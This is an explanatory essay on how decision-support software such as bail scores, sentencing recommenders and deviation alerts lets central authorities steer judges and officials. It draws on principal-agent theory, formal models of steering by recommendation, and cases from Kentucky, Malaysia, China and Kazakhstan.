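# Decision aids as instruments of central control over judges and officials

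## What are decision aids, and why would a central authority want them?

A decision aid is a tool that informs, recommends or checks a decision which a human still formally makes. Courts and public agencies give these tools, today mostly software, to judges who rule on bail and sentences and to officials who grant benefits or detain migrants. The configurer, meaning the person or body that sets the tool's data, scores, permitted outputs and warnings, often works somewhere else and never meets the people whose cases the tool processes. A single change by the configurer takes effect everywhere the tool is used, so a ministry, a supreme court or an agency's headquarters may value decision aids as a means of control as well as a convenience.

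### A case file on an official's desk

In an invented case, an official in a benefits agency opens the file of a claimant who did three weeks of warehouse work and reported the earnings nine weeks late. The statute allows any response from no action to a 26-week suspension of benefit. The screen shows a prediction, a score of 71 out of 100 for the likelihood that the claimant hid the earnings on purpose. The agency has set a cut-off of 60, the score at which the proposed outcome changes from a warning to a suspension. The claimant's score is above the cut-off, so the screen also shows a recommendation, an explicit proposed decision, to suspend benefit for 13 weeks.

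The next tab shows a similar-case system, which is software that retrieves earlier decisions in cases like the current one. It lists five cases from the past year. Four ended in suspensions of 10 to 16 weeks and one in a warning.

The official then reads a letter in the file, which was not used in the score, and learns that the claimant had an accident at the warehouse and spent two months in hospital. The official chooses a warning. This is an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. When the official tries to issue the warning, a deviation alert appears. This is an automatic notice that the decision lies outside the expected range, here a suspension of 8 to 18 weeks. The official must type reasons into a box, and a copy goes to the head of the team. The warning still goes out and the statute has not changed, but a suspension would have taken one click and no explanation.

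The software a judge uses to decide on bail or a sentence can have the same features. Chinese court platforms and the detention tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) are working examples.

### Why lawmakers grant discretion and superiors distrust it

Discretion is the range of lawful choices open to a judge or official in a single case. In the example it runs from no action to 26 weeks. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. His 1956 essay, the subject of *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes it as a reasoned and constrained way of handling cases that the law leaves open. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2026) cites a looser definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, under which an officer has discretion wherever the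 effective limits on the officer's power leave a choice between courses of action. The difference between lawful and effective limits matters because a decision aid can leave the lawful range untouched but make part of it more trouble to use, as the tool in the example did.

Lawmakers grant discretion because they cannot foresee the facts of every case, such as every accident that might delay a benefits form. Lipsky (1980) gave two more reasons in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges who deal directly with the public. Many of their situations are too complicated for programmed instructions, and people want compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Adding rules does not reliably remove discretion either. Lipsky observed that American welfare regulations had grown so long, and changed so often, that staff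 could follow only the most basic of them and had to choose among the rest.

Superiors have several reasons for distrust. Schmidt and Scott (2021), in *Regulatory discretion*, name two that concern the rule of law: discretion transfers decisions from legislators to departments and frontline staff, and officials may apply norms of fairness and equality unevenly. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, report examples of the second from the old Dutch student-grant office. Officials there gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for university without help. Corruption is another reason. Hutchinson (2021), in a reference article on frontline officials, mentions informal payments, especially in developing countries.

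Attitudes to discretion also depend on who will hold it. The chapter *Discretion and Rules* remarks that whether a lawyer prefers discretion or rules sometimes depends simply on how the lawyer expects the judge to use the discretion. A minister can reason in the same way, so a minister who publicly calls for consistency may also want particular outcomes.

### The principal-agent problem

The remaining reason for distrust is disobedience, which economists model as a principal-agent problem. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) defines this as a situation in which a principal arranges for an agent to do something that benefits the principal but requires the agent to make an effort or give up an advantage, and the principal cannot enforce the agent's promise perfectly and for free. In a court system or an agency, the superior cannot see each case,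 and the subordinate may want something different from what the superior wants. The standard remedy is to reward the agent by results and to pay for monitoring. Both parts fit casework badly, because nobody can easily measure whether a decision was just, and a superior who studies each file again repeats the subordinate's work.

Lipsky explained how subordinates' aims can differ from their managers'. Managers want results that match the agency's objectives. Frontline workers want to stay safe and to get through their cases, which are too many for the resources they have. They also defend their autonomy, partly because they regard some of the managers' aims as illegitimate. Lipsky argued that the routines and shortcuts they adopt "effectively become the public policies they carry out," so that a welfare office's routines determine welfare policy in practice, whatever the legislature wrote.

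Lipsky's cases show how hard it is to govern such people by rule alone. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. An applicant who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many staff disliked the rule and wanted to keep favoring their traditional clients, elderly poor whites. They interpreted the exceptions broadly, coached favored applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and worked on the files they wanted while others stayed lost. Project managers hid vacancies from the central office. In New York, after the state imposed mandatory life sentences for selling even small amounts of some drugs, District Attorney Richard Kuh charged some defendants with lesser crimes whose penalties seemed proportionate. Lipsky chose these cases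 as illustrations, so they do not establish how often frontline workers resist, but they suggest what a central authority would want from software. A system that held all the Boston files and generated the offers would have prevented the lost files and much of the favoritism. It would not have revealed the unreported vacancies, because a central database contains only what local staff enter.

### Control through procedure

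A principal who cannot watch every decision an agent makes can instead design the process for making them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, made this argument about American politicians and the agencies to which they delegate. Elected officials have little time for oversight, but administrative procedures let them keep an agency's decisions close to their preferences without monitoring the agency or even knowing what it is doing.

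The 1989 article explains why politicians would rather constrain an agency beforehand than correct it afterwards. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President agree on a policy, and the agency carries out a somewhat different one. If the new policy lies between their three positions, at least one of them prefers it to the original bargain and can veto any correction. Procedures reduce this danger in several ways. A requirement to announce and justify a change in advance gives politicians time to act before the new policy has defenders. The burden of proof also affects whom the agency's decisions favor. Requiring a company to prove a drug safe before sale favors different interests from requiring the regulator to prove a chemical dangerous. Complaints from the groups that the law was meant to benefit, known as "fire alarms", spare politicians from monitoring the agency themselves. McCubbins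 and colleagues describe the overall aim as stacking the deck in favor of the constituencies that the lawmakers wanted to help.

Their theory concerns legislatures and whole agencies, and only part of it applies to individual officials. A high court or a ministry can often reverse one decision without assembling a coalition, but it has too many decisions to review each one. Still, the devices in the theory have close counterparts in the benefits example. The box for reasons works like a burden of proof on lenient decisions but not on severe ones, and the alert warns the superior early. Software can also compare every decision with an expected range at almost no extra cost, whereas a human inspector could only check a sample.

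A central authority that designs an agency's procedures may still not get the result it wants. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the reform of doctors' fees in Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for older people. The agency had to publish its proposals and take comments. It responded more to physicians who expected to lose income than to the reform's intended beneficiaries, the opposite of what should happen if the procedures were designed to favor those beneficiaries.

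### From the caseworker to the designer

Bovens and Zouridis studied how officials' discretion changed as computers took over their procedures. In the Dutch student-grant office, officials once knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. The office began to mechanize in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But automating one step obliged the office to standardize the steps before it, because a printed decision needs fixed categories, and those categories determine which facts an official must collect. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the official accepted or rejected it. Officials remained formally responsible, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, in practice they merely pressed a button. After a new statute removed that step in 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

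They call the first stage a street-level bureaucracy, the second, in which officials work through fixed electronic forms, a screen-level bureaucracy, and the last, which is fully automated, a system-level bureaucracy. Decision aids, as the term is used here, belong to the middle stage, when a human still signs the decision.

Discretion passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turned a statute's vague terms into definitions and decision trees, because they had to choose among possible readings. The designers of the student-grant system, for instance, built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every applicant until somebody notices, not just the cases handled by one caseworker.

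Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process routine legal decisions, and it fits statutes with an if-then structure better than laws that require an official to weigh interests. They excluded judges, whom Lipsky had counted among street-level bureaucrats, so separate evidence is needed on whether the same shift can occur in a courtroom. Other scholars argue that information technology can strengthen frontline judgment by supplying better information. Goldsmith and Yang, who review that debate, conclude that AI redistributes discretion across levels of an institution. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar's 2007 study of Dutch subsidies, in which computer monitoring recorded what staff decided but not how much discretion they used. A superior with such a system sees more decisions but may not understand them better.

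### What the configurer sets

The power that moved to the designers consists of particular settings. The invented benefits tool has eight that matter.

| Setting | What the configurer decides | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Which facts enter the score | The length of the delay counts; the hospital letter does not |
| Weights | How far each fact moves the score | A long delay adds more points than a clean record removes |
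| Cut-offs | The score at which the recommendation changes | 60 points separate a warning from a suspension |
| Permitted outputs | Which recommendations the tool can display | "Warn" and "suspend", but never "take no action" |
| Comparison set | The earlier cases against which the tool measures a new decision | Last year's files from the whole country |
| Duty to explain | Which choices require written reasons | Reasons for an override, none for following the tool |
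| Alert recipients | Who learns of a deviation | The head of the team |
| Consequences | What follows for the official | Escalation, meaning review by a superior, after repeated overrides |

Small changes here can have the same effect as a policy directive. Suppose the agency handles 40,000 late reports a year and a tenth of them score between 50 and 59. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 changes 4,000 recommendations a year from warnings to suspensions. How many decisions change depends on how often officials follow the tool. Officials can read a memo ordering more suspensions, and perhaps dispute or leak it, but they may have no way of knowing that the cut-off has moved.

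### Three possible configurers

A central authority, such as a justice ministry or an agency's headquarters, may want uniform decisions or may want to advance a policy, and its settings apply across the country. A local superior, such as a court president or the head of a regional office, has narrower concerns, such as a backlog or a good record with headquarters. Local superiors may have no access to the tool's weights, but they still hold real power if they receive its alerts and write the appraisals. The supplier that builds the tool may have no policy aim, but it still has to decide what counts as a "late" report or a "similar" case, and its customers may never examine those definitions.

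Control over one tool's settings can be split among all of these. Anyone who claims that software gives the center control over judges or officials therefore needs to show who can change which setting. If only the supplier understands the weights, the ministry has a new principal-agent problem, with the supplier as the agent. Bovens and Zouridis raised a related concern about accountability, noting that Dutch ministers and politicians had approved the budgets and the amended regulations without any explicit debate on whether the transformation was desirable.

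### When does advice become an instruction?

Formally, a recommendation remains advice as long as the judge or official may lawfully reject it. By that test, the Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s were still receiving advice when they pressed their button. The number of overrides is a better indication, but an ambiguous one, because officials who rarely depart from a tool may simply agree with it. A more demanding test is what happens to an official who disagrees: whether the outcome they prefer is still on the screen, how much extra work it takes to choose it, who hears about it, and whether it can damage their career. Two tools that make identical recommendations can differ on all of these points, so one may be advice while the other works as an order.

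## How can a recommendation steer someone who is free to reject it?

A recommendation can change the decision of a person who is free to reject it in three ways. First, it can give them information. A benefits official who sees a proposal to suspend learns that the claimant scored above the cut-off, and may think worse of the claimant. Second, it can set a reference point, so that a 13-week suspension feels like the ordinary outcome and a warning feels like a departure. Third, it can protect whoever follows it from blame. If a claimant who got only a warning cheats the agency again, an official who warned on the tool's advice can point to the tool, while one who overrode a proposal to suspend has to defend a personal judgment.

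An official with better information than the tool can discount its output. But even an official who thinks the tool is wrong may still follow its recommendation, because doing so offers protection from blame.

### Steering by adjusting the number

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) worked out how far the first route could go. They imagined an algorithm whose designers want to control the final decision rather than predict accurately, and can influence it only through recommendations. A "judge", their word for any human decision-maker, receives a recommendation n between 0 and 1 and makes a decision on the same scale. The judge's decision rule, g(n), gives the decision that follows each recommendation.

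Their main example is a loan manager. People tend to underweight large probabilities, so the manager treats a good chance of repayment as less good than it is. Suppose the manager's rule is

g(n) = n^0.5 / (n^0.5 + (1 − n)^0.5)

and the algorithm estimates that an applicant has a 0.80 chance of repaying. If it reports 0.80, the manager decides as if the chance were 0.67. If it reports 0.94, the manager decides as if the chance were 0.80. The arithmetic is easier in odds. A chance of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and this rule takes the square root of the odds, which gives 2 to 1, or 0.67. To finish at 4 to 1, the recommendation has to start at 16 to 1, or 0.94.

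The adjustment can differ between groups. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient to women than to men given the same recommendation. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a woman and a man, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

In the paper's terms, the algorithm has full control of a case if some recommendation leads the judge to the decision its designers want. This happens exactly when that decision is within the range the judge is willing to consider. The loan manager's rule runs from 0 to 1, so the designers can reach any target. But no recommendation will produce a short sentence from a judge who considers only long ones for murder. If the designers also want a long sentence, the algorithm may still have full control over that judge's murder cases.

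### How a configurer could learn the rule

To steer an official this way, whoever configures the algorithm must know how the official responds to its recommendations. Xu and Dean prove that the official's past decisions can reveal this, even if the algorithm made only truthful recommendations while it collected them.

Under the loan manager's rule, the log odds of the decision are a straight-line function of the log odds of the recommendation. The slope of the line measures how strongly the manager responds to recommendations, and its height measures how lenient the manager is toward applicants of a certain kind. Two points determine a line, so the configurer needs two applicants who look the same to the manager but received different recommendations, plus enough variety among the other applicants to separate the effects of their characteristics. Such pairs arise naturally because the algorithm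 uses facts that the manager does not look at.

Real officials are less consistent than this, so whoever configures the aid would need many more cases. But an agency that stores each recommendation with the final decision already collects the necessary data.

### What a suspicious official can do

Now suppose the judge knows about the steering and wants to be more lenient than the configurer. When the true probability is 0.50, this judge prefers to double the odds and decide as if it were 0.67. The configurer responds by recommending 0.33, which becomes 0.50 when the judge doubles the odds. The judge then works out that 0.33 stands for 0.50 and goes back to deciding at 0.67. The configurer lowers the recommendation to 0.20 and, after the judge's next adjustment, to 0.11. In the long run nearly everybody receives a recommendation close to 0, and the judge can no longer learn anything from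 it.

Xu and Dean show that if both sides foresee this contest, they settle on coarse information. The recommendation identifies only a band, such as low, middle or high, and the judge chooses the decision that seems best for the whole band. They adapt this result from Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of "cheap talk", which concerns messages that carry no direct penalty, sent between parties with different aims. The configurer would have a reason to skew a precise recommendation, so the judge would have no reason to accept it as stated. A band is more credible because misreporting it usually moves the decision further than the configurer wants. As the disagreement grows, even the most informative arrangement can have only a few bands. If the disagreement is large enough, there is only one band, and the judge receives the same recommendation in every case.

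Suspicion is therefore a defense, but it also deprives the judge of accurate information that would have been useful. It also requires the judge to know which way the configurer leans. Xu and Dean do not explain how a judge would find this out, and an official who sees only one caseload may have little evidence of it.

### Whose ideal decision?

The model assumes that the algorithm can calculate the ideal decision in every case without error, and that the judge has no information the algorithm lacks. Both assumptions make control look easier than it would be in practice. Xu and Dean present their results as the limit of what is possible under the best conditions.

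The second assumption fails in the benefits example, where the official read a hospital letter that the score left out. A configurer who studied that official's record would find unexplained leniency and might raise the recommendations to offset it, even though the official had good reasons to be lenient. Xu and Dean acknowledge that it is difficult to separate an official's biases from private information.

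The proofs about control don't require the "ideal" decision to be a good one. The same equations apply to whatever target the configurer chooses. If the applicant has a 0.80 chance of repaying but the configurer wants the manager to treat that chance as 0.20, the recommendation that achieves this is 0.06. The false number in the original example corrected the manager's error and led to a decision that fitted the facts, whereas this one leads to a decision that doesn't fit them, and the manager still signs it. Xu and Dean call this danger "accountability laundering", in which the designers get the decision they want and the human answers for it.

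The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the method on real officials. Whoever configures a decision aid can also use a cruder method that requires no study of individuals, by keeping the scores accurate and choosing what the aid recommends for each score.

### Advice that changes the cost of a mistake

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) present a model and argue that a recommendation can change what a person wants to do as well as what the person believes.

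In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant. Detaining someone who would have behaved well carries a loss of c₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or misses court carries a loss of c₂. A judge who considers only these losses releases the defendant if the probability of misconduct is no higher than c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). McLaughlin and Spiess add a further loss, Δ, which the judge bears only after releasing someone against a recommendation to detain who then commits misconduct. A recommendation to detain therefore lowers the highest probability at which the judge will release to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

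If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 3, the judge releases defendants with up to a 25 percent chance of misconduct. If Δ is 2, the limit falls to about 17 percent whenever the tool recommends detention. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 20 percent then goes to jail because of the recommendation, even if it has not changed the judge's estimate.

The added penalty for a mistake made against advice could come from institutions, since a bad outcome is more likely to bring an audit or a public outcry if the judge ignored advice. It could also come from psychology. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they measure both from a reference point, which here is the recommended action. If a judge feels losses twice as strongly as gains, going against advice doubles the penalty for a mistake. Fear of blame and attachment to a reference point take the same mathematical form, so it may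 not be possible to tell from a record of decisions which one was at work.

Either way, judges follow the tool too often and fail to use what only they know about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving a recommendation can make decisions worse than giving none. They advise a designer who shares the judge's aims to issue the distorting recommendation less often, and to consider giving none in borderline cases.

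The advice changes if the designer and the judge weigh mistakes differently. McLaughlin and Spiess note that the pressure to conform may then improve decisions by the designer's standards. A designer who wants more detention would have reason to issue recommendations in borderline cases where a neutral designer might give none. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a designer who penalizes every departure from a recommendation, whatever the outcome. A judge may then follow a recommendation they are certain is wrong.

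### Bail in Kentucky

Most tools introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but Kentucky introduced them at different times. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this difference in timing to study about 131,000 initial bail decisions that the state's district judges made between March 2011 and June 2013.

The Kentucky tool was a points score. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points. Another pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous conviction for a misdemeanor added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then telephoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes whether to demand money for the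 defendant's release. Albright calls a decision not to demand money "lenient bail".

A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It did not change how risk was scored. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

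The legislature set the cut-off at 14 points in response to growth in the number of people behind bars. About 90 percent of cases fell below that cut-off, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. The legislature could have used either cut-off with the same scores, so choosing 14 was a policy decision.

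Albright mainly compares defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points has almost the same predicted risk as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the score of 13 came with a recommendation. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because the label also changes from moderate to high at the cut-off, and defendants just above it were more likely to have felony records. Albright therefore measured the gap in lenient bail between defendants just below and just above the cut-off, before and after the law. The gap grew from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points, and this increase of 6.2 percentage points is a first estimate of how much the recommendation added.

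This estimate needs a correction because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had already done so by examining the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After the correction, the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off, so the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off.

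Albright also examined people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk," but the share who received lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. The study's main weakness is having less than three months of data from before the law, which makes its estimate of the earlier gap imprecise.

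Even after the change, judges refused lenient bail to roughly seven in ten defendants just below the cut-off. The legislature had changed many decisions without coming close to dictating them. Results elsewhere vary. A sentencing tool in Virginia changed judges' decisions little overall, while ICE appears to have changed its officers' decisions a great deal by removing an output from its detention tool.

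Kentucky used a checklist, so the effect did not depend on advanced AI. The study cannot show whether judges would respond more strongly to a language model that gave a fluent written argument with its advice. Xu and Dean also left open how much an explanation would add to a recommendation's influence.

### Was it protection from blame?

Albright proposes that a lenient recommendation influences judges by changing who is blamed for a mistake. Judges could already hear the risk levels, so a recommendation that only repeated them should not have changed decisions by informing them. Judges lean toward severity because releasing someone who then commits a crime is a visible mistake, while nobody can observe the mistake of detaining someone harmless. A lenient recommendation eases this pressure because the judge no longer bears all the blame. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as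 suggesting that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The direct evidence for this is anecdotal, and none of it comes from Kentucky. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal over low bail for a man who later killed, complaining in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

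Other explanations also fit the data. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature's view of good bail policy. They may have treated lenient bail as the new default, or found it easier not to give a reason. Albright's records contain no measure of blame. A sharper test would be whether the recommendation had more effect on judges who were more exposed to public criticism.

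One reason to prefer the blame explanation to a simple fear of contradicting the tool is that Kentucky's judges had little to fear from ignoring its recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model adds a penalty for mistakes made against advice. But a Kentucky judge who wrongly rejected advice to release someone had jailed a harmless person, and McLaughlin and Spiess note that such mistakes rarely attract scrutiny. Judges did have something to gain from being able to cite the recommendation, so protection from blame is a plausible cause of the change, though not yet a demonstrated one.

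### Recommended sentences in Malaysia

The Kentucky tool advised on one yes-or-no question, but courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, use software that recommends the sentence itself. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems. It first covered two offenses, drug possession and rape, and drew on cases from 2014 to 2019, according to SoyaCincau (2020). David Wong, then chief judge of the two states, said it would bring consistency and save magistrates from looking up earlier cases during a hearing.

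The magistrate enters facts about the offender and the offense. The University of Oxford's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) lists age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. Wong's successor, Abang Iskandar, gave a slightly different list that included gender when Liew interviewed him for *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*. The software compares these facts with past cases and recommends a range of sentences. Outsiders know less about how it gets from the facts to the recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, Khong and Ho (2022) had to hypothesize about the software's components from what one judgment disclosed, and discussed two standard statistical methods, linear and logistic regression, as candidates.

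The recommendation is not binding. Abang Iskandar told Liew that judges could depart from it where a case had features the software did not consider, and that their discretion "has never been compromised". Departing from it would have been less comfortable at the first hearing, the system's launch in Kota Kinabalu in February 2020. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes a large courtroom screen that displayed the recommendation while Wong and the Chief Justice of Malaysia looked on. The magistrate imposed the nine months that the software proposed. Judges later acted more independently. According to MalaysiaNow (2022), the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, found that judges in the two states had followed the recommendation in only a third of cases. In the others, some judges were more lenient and some more severe.

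That figure does not measure the software's influence. Xu and Dean's loan manager chooses the recommended number at only a few points on the scale, yet the algorithm controls every decision. Similarly, a magistrate who would have imposed 18 months might see a recommendation of 10 and settle on 12. The court record would show a departure from the recommendation, even though it had shortened the sentence by a third. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need comparable cases decided without a recommendation, as in Kentucky.

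Magistrates have departed from the software's recommendations in individual cases. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, a 2020 case about 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, the software recommended 10 months. The magistrate imposed 12 to deter others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the software proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800.

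The Kuala Lumpur case reflects the software's spread. In July 2021 the Federal Court's registrar announced that the software would be introduced in phases across Peninsular Malaysia. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) described the rollout as still under way four years later. According to the Oxford survey, the recommendations there derive from sentences that courts in Sabah and Sarawak had passed, so past decisions in those two states now guide magistrates elsewhere in the country.

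SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Sentenced 2 Drug Accused Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that a defense lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected to the software at the first hearing, arguing that it breached the Federal Constitution's protections of personal liberty and equality before the law. Hamid accepted that the magistrate was free to decide whether to use the software, but he feared that "it might affect the court's thinking in sentencing" and planned to take the issue to the High Court.

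None of the decisions in the Oxford survey, which runs to July 2026, settles the constitutional question. The closest is a 2025 High Court appeal in which a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine argued that the 10 months the software recommended was excessive. The court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had considered everything relevant and applied the right principles. Malaysia still has no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings, so magistrates continue to use the software under their general duties of independence and diligence.

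## How does a deviation alert work, and what does it cost to deviate?

A deviation alert comes after a judge has drafted a decision outside the expected range, whereas a recommendation comes before the decision. A judge who ignores every recommendation can therefore still trigger an alert.

### The steps of an alert

An invented theft case shows the usual sequence.

1. The software extracts the facts from the file: the amount stolen, any previous convictions, whether the defendant confessed or repaid the victim.
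2. It predicts an expected sentence from earlier judgments, here 24 months.
3. It applies a permitted band that the configurer has chosen. A band of 20 percent either side runs from 19.2 to 28.8 months.
4. It compares the judge's draft, which proposes 30 months, with the band.
5. It warns the judge, a superior or both.
6. It asks the judge for reasons, and may refuse to issue the judgment until the judge enters some.
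7. It stores the draft, the warning, the reasons and the final sentence under the judge's name.

An error in the first step carries through to all the others. If the software misses a previous conviction, the expected sentence comes out too low and an ordinary sentence looks harsh.

Fan Chuanming's *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Panoptic Watch", 2024) describes software built by Chinese courts that predicts the likely judgment from similar cases. It automatically issues a warning when a judge's draft departs substantially from that prediction, so that the court's president or a division head can step in.

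### How the band decides the number of alerts

Suppose a court hears 500 theft cases with identical recorded facts, so the expected sentence in each is 24 months. The cases still differ in ways the data do not record, such as how badly the theft frightened the victim. Suppose these differences justify sentences that follow a bell curve around 24 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and that the judges get every case exactly right. About two-thirds of the sentences then fall between 20 and 28 months.

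A band of 20 percent allows 4.8 months either side, or 1.2 standard deviations. About 23 percent of a bell curve lies outside that range, so the software flags 115 of the 500 sentences. A band of 10 percent allows 2.4 months, or 0.6 standard deviations, and the software flags about 55 percent, or 274 sentences. By changing one setting, the configurer has more than doubled how often judges must explain themselves, even though no sentence is wrong in either case.

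Suppose instead that ten of the 500 sentences are each 6 months too long. The wider band flags about six of them, along with 113 sound sentences, so about one alert in twenty concerns a real error. The narrower band flags eight, but it produces about 277 alerts in total. Neither band flags a mistaken sentence that falls inside it, so no alert appears if a defendant who deserved 16 months receives the expected 24.

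The configurer can also move the center of the band. If the expected sentence rises from 24 to 26 months while the cases stay the same, a band of 20 percent on either side runs from 20.8 to 31.2 months. The total number of alerts rises only from 115 to 124, but the software now flags 106 sentences as too lenient and 18 as too harsh, whereas the two groups were equal before. Judges now have to defend leniency about six times as often as severity, and a superior who watched only the total would miss this change.

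### The judge's choice

A judge whose draft triggers an alert can keep the sentence or move it inside the band. Keeping it makes sense to the judge only if

J > T + E + C

where J is the value the judge places on the more just sentence, T is the time it takes to write reasons, E is the discomfort of exposure to colleagues and superiors, and C is the expected career cost, meaning the chance that the departure counts against the judge multiplied by the harm it would do. The defendant's interest enters the calculation only through J, and only as far as the judge cares about it.

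Suppose the three costs together matter as much to a judge as moving a sentence 2 months away from the length the judge thinks is right. The upper limit of the 10 percent band is 26.4 months. A judge who thinks 28 months is right conforms, because that means lowering the sentence by only 1.6 months. One who thinks 30 months is right would have to lower it by 3.6 months, and writes the reasons instead. Of the 274 departures, about 138 disappear as judges move sentences to the edge of the band, and 136 remain.

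The court's statistics would then show that departures had halved. A court president could report this as a gain in consistency, and nobody could tell from the records that 138 defendants had received sentences their own judges thought mistaken. The effect can also reinforce itself, because conformity reduces the standard deviation of sentences, in this example from 4 months to about 3.8. A configurer who defines the band in standard deviations and updates it each year will therefore tighten it without intending to.

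The duty to explain causes this tilt because it applies only to departures. If judges had to give equally full reasons for every sentence, conforming would save no time, and T would drop out of the comparison. Such a rule would slow the court down, which may be why few designers would choose it. The one-sided duty also means that superiors read why judges departed in 136 cases but not why they conformed in the others, so they can find bad reasons for departing more easily than bad reasons for conforming.

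An alert that counts toward a judge's appraisal works like the blanket penalty on departures that McLaughlin and Spiess considered, because it arrives before anyone knows whether the sentence was good.

Fan argues that appraisal makes conformity the rational choice for Chinese judges. Appraisal results affect a judge's grade, bonus and continued place among the court's authorized judges, and the system relies heavily on measures a computer can count. Fan concludes that a judge who thinks in economic terms does best by restricting their own discretion and satisfying the formal standard, which saves time, avoids liability and increases output. Fan uses court rules and policy documents to establish this incentive but does not measure how strongly judges respond to it.

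If Fan is right, a court could keep the alerts and reduce the pressure on judges by not using the alerts to appraise them. *人工智能辅助刑事诉讼决策的正当性及风险消解* ("Justification and Risk Elimination of Artificial Intelligence Assisting Criminal Procedure Decision-making"), an article on sentencing aids, also proposes reforming how courts appraise judges, to counter what it describes as the erosion of their discretion.

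### Who sees the warning

An alert that only the judge sees works like a spell-checker. It may show that the judge typed 30 months instead of 20 or overlooked a confession, and the judge can dismiss it if the sentence was intended. In the formula, E and C are close to zero. The judge has no reason to fear anyone for deviating, but may still feel drawn toward the expected sentence, as with any recommendation.

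Sending the same alert to a superior adds both costs and also points the superior to sentences they may dislike, perhaps while the judge can still change them. A third design shows the judge the alert first and informs the superior only if the judge signs anyway. The judge can then change the sentence without the superior knowing, so this design may produce more conformity than its mild appearance suggests.

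China's courts treat the alert as a tool for superiors. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, in The Diplomat, reports that the "abnormal judgment warning" some courts developed goes to the judge's superiors, and that courts used it mainly to monitor criminal sentences. The Supreme People's Court's official opinions on artificial intelligence (2022) list finding similar cases as help with deciding cases, but put deviation warnings under court management, next to the prevention of corruption. The same document gives every user the right to decline AI assistance, though this does little for a judge if the user of the warning is the court president.

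### Alert tools outside China

Kazakhstan has the closest known counterpart. In *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, Mergaliyev, writing as chairman of the country's Supreme Court, says that a system called Digital Judicial Analytics entered full operation in December 2023. It can search a database of more than 15 million final decisions, compare decisions, "identify anomalies" and predict the outcome of a civil case. Mergaliyev presents it as a way for judges to keep their practice consistent by consulting earlier decisions and their outcomes on appeal.

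The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan* (2026) describes the same functions, dates the service to 2022 and adds that only judges and court staff can use it. Neither account explains what counts as an anomaly, whether the system checks drafts or only finished judgments, who sees the result, or whether a judge must respond. The two accounts establish that Kazakhstan's courts have software capable of finding unusual decisions, but not that anyone uses it to supervise judges.

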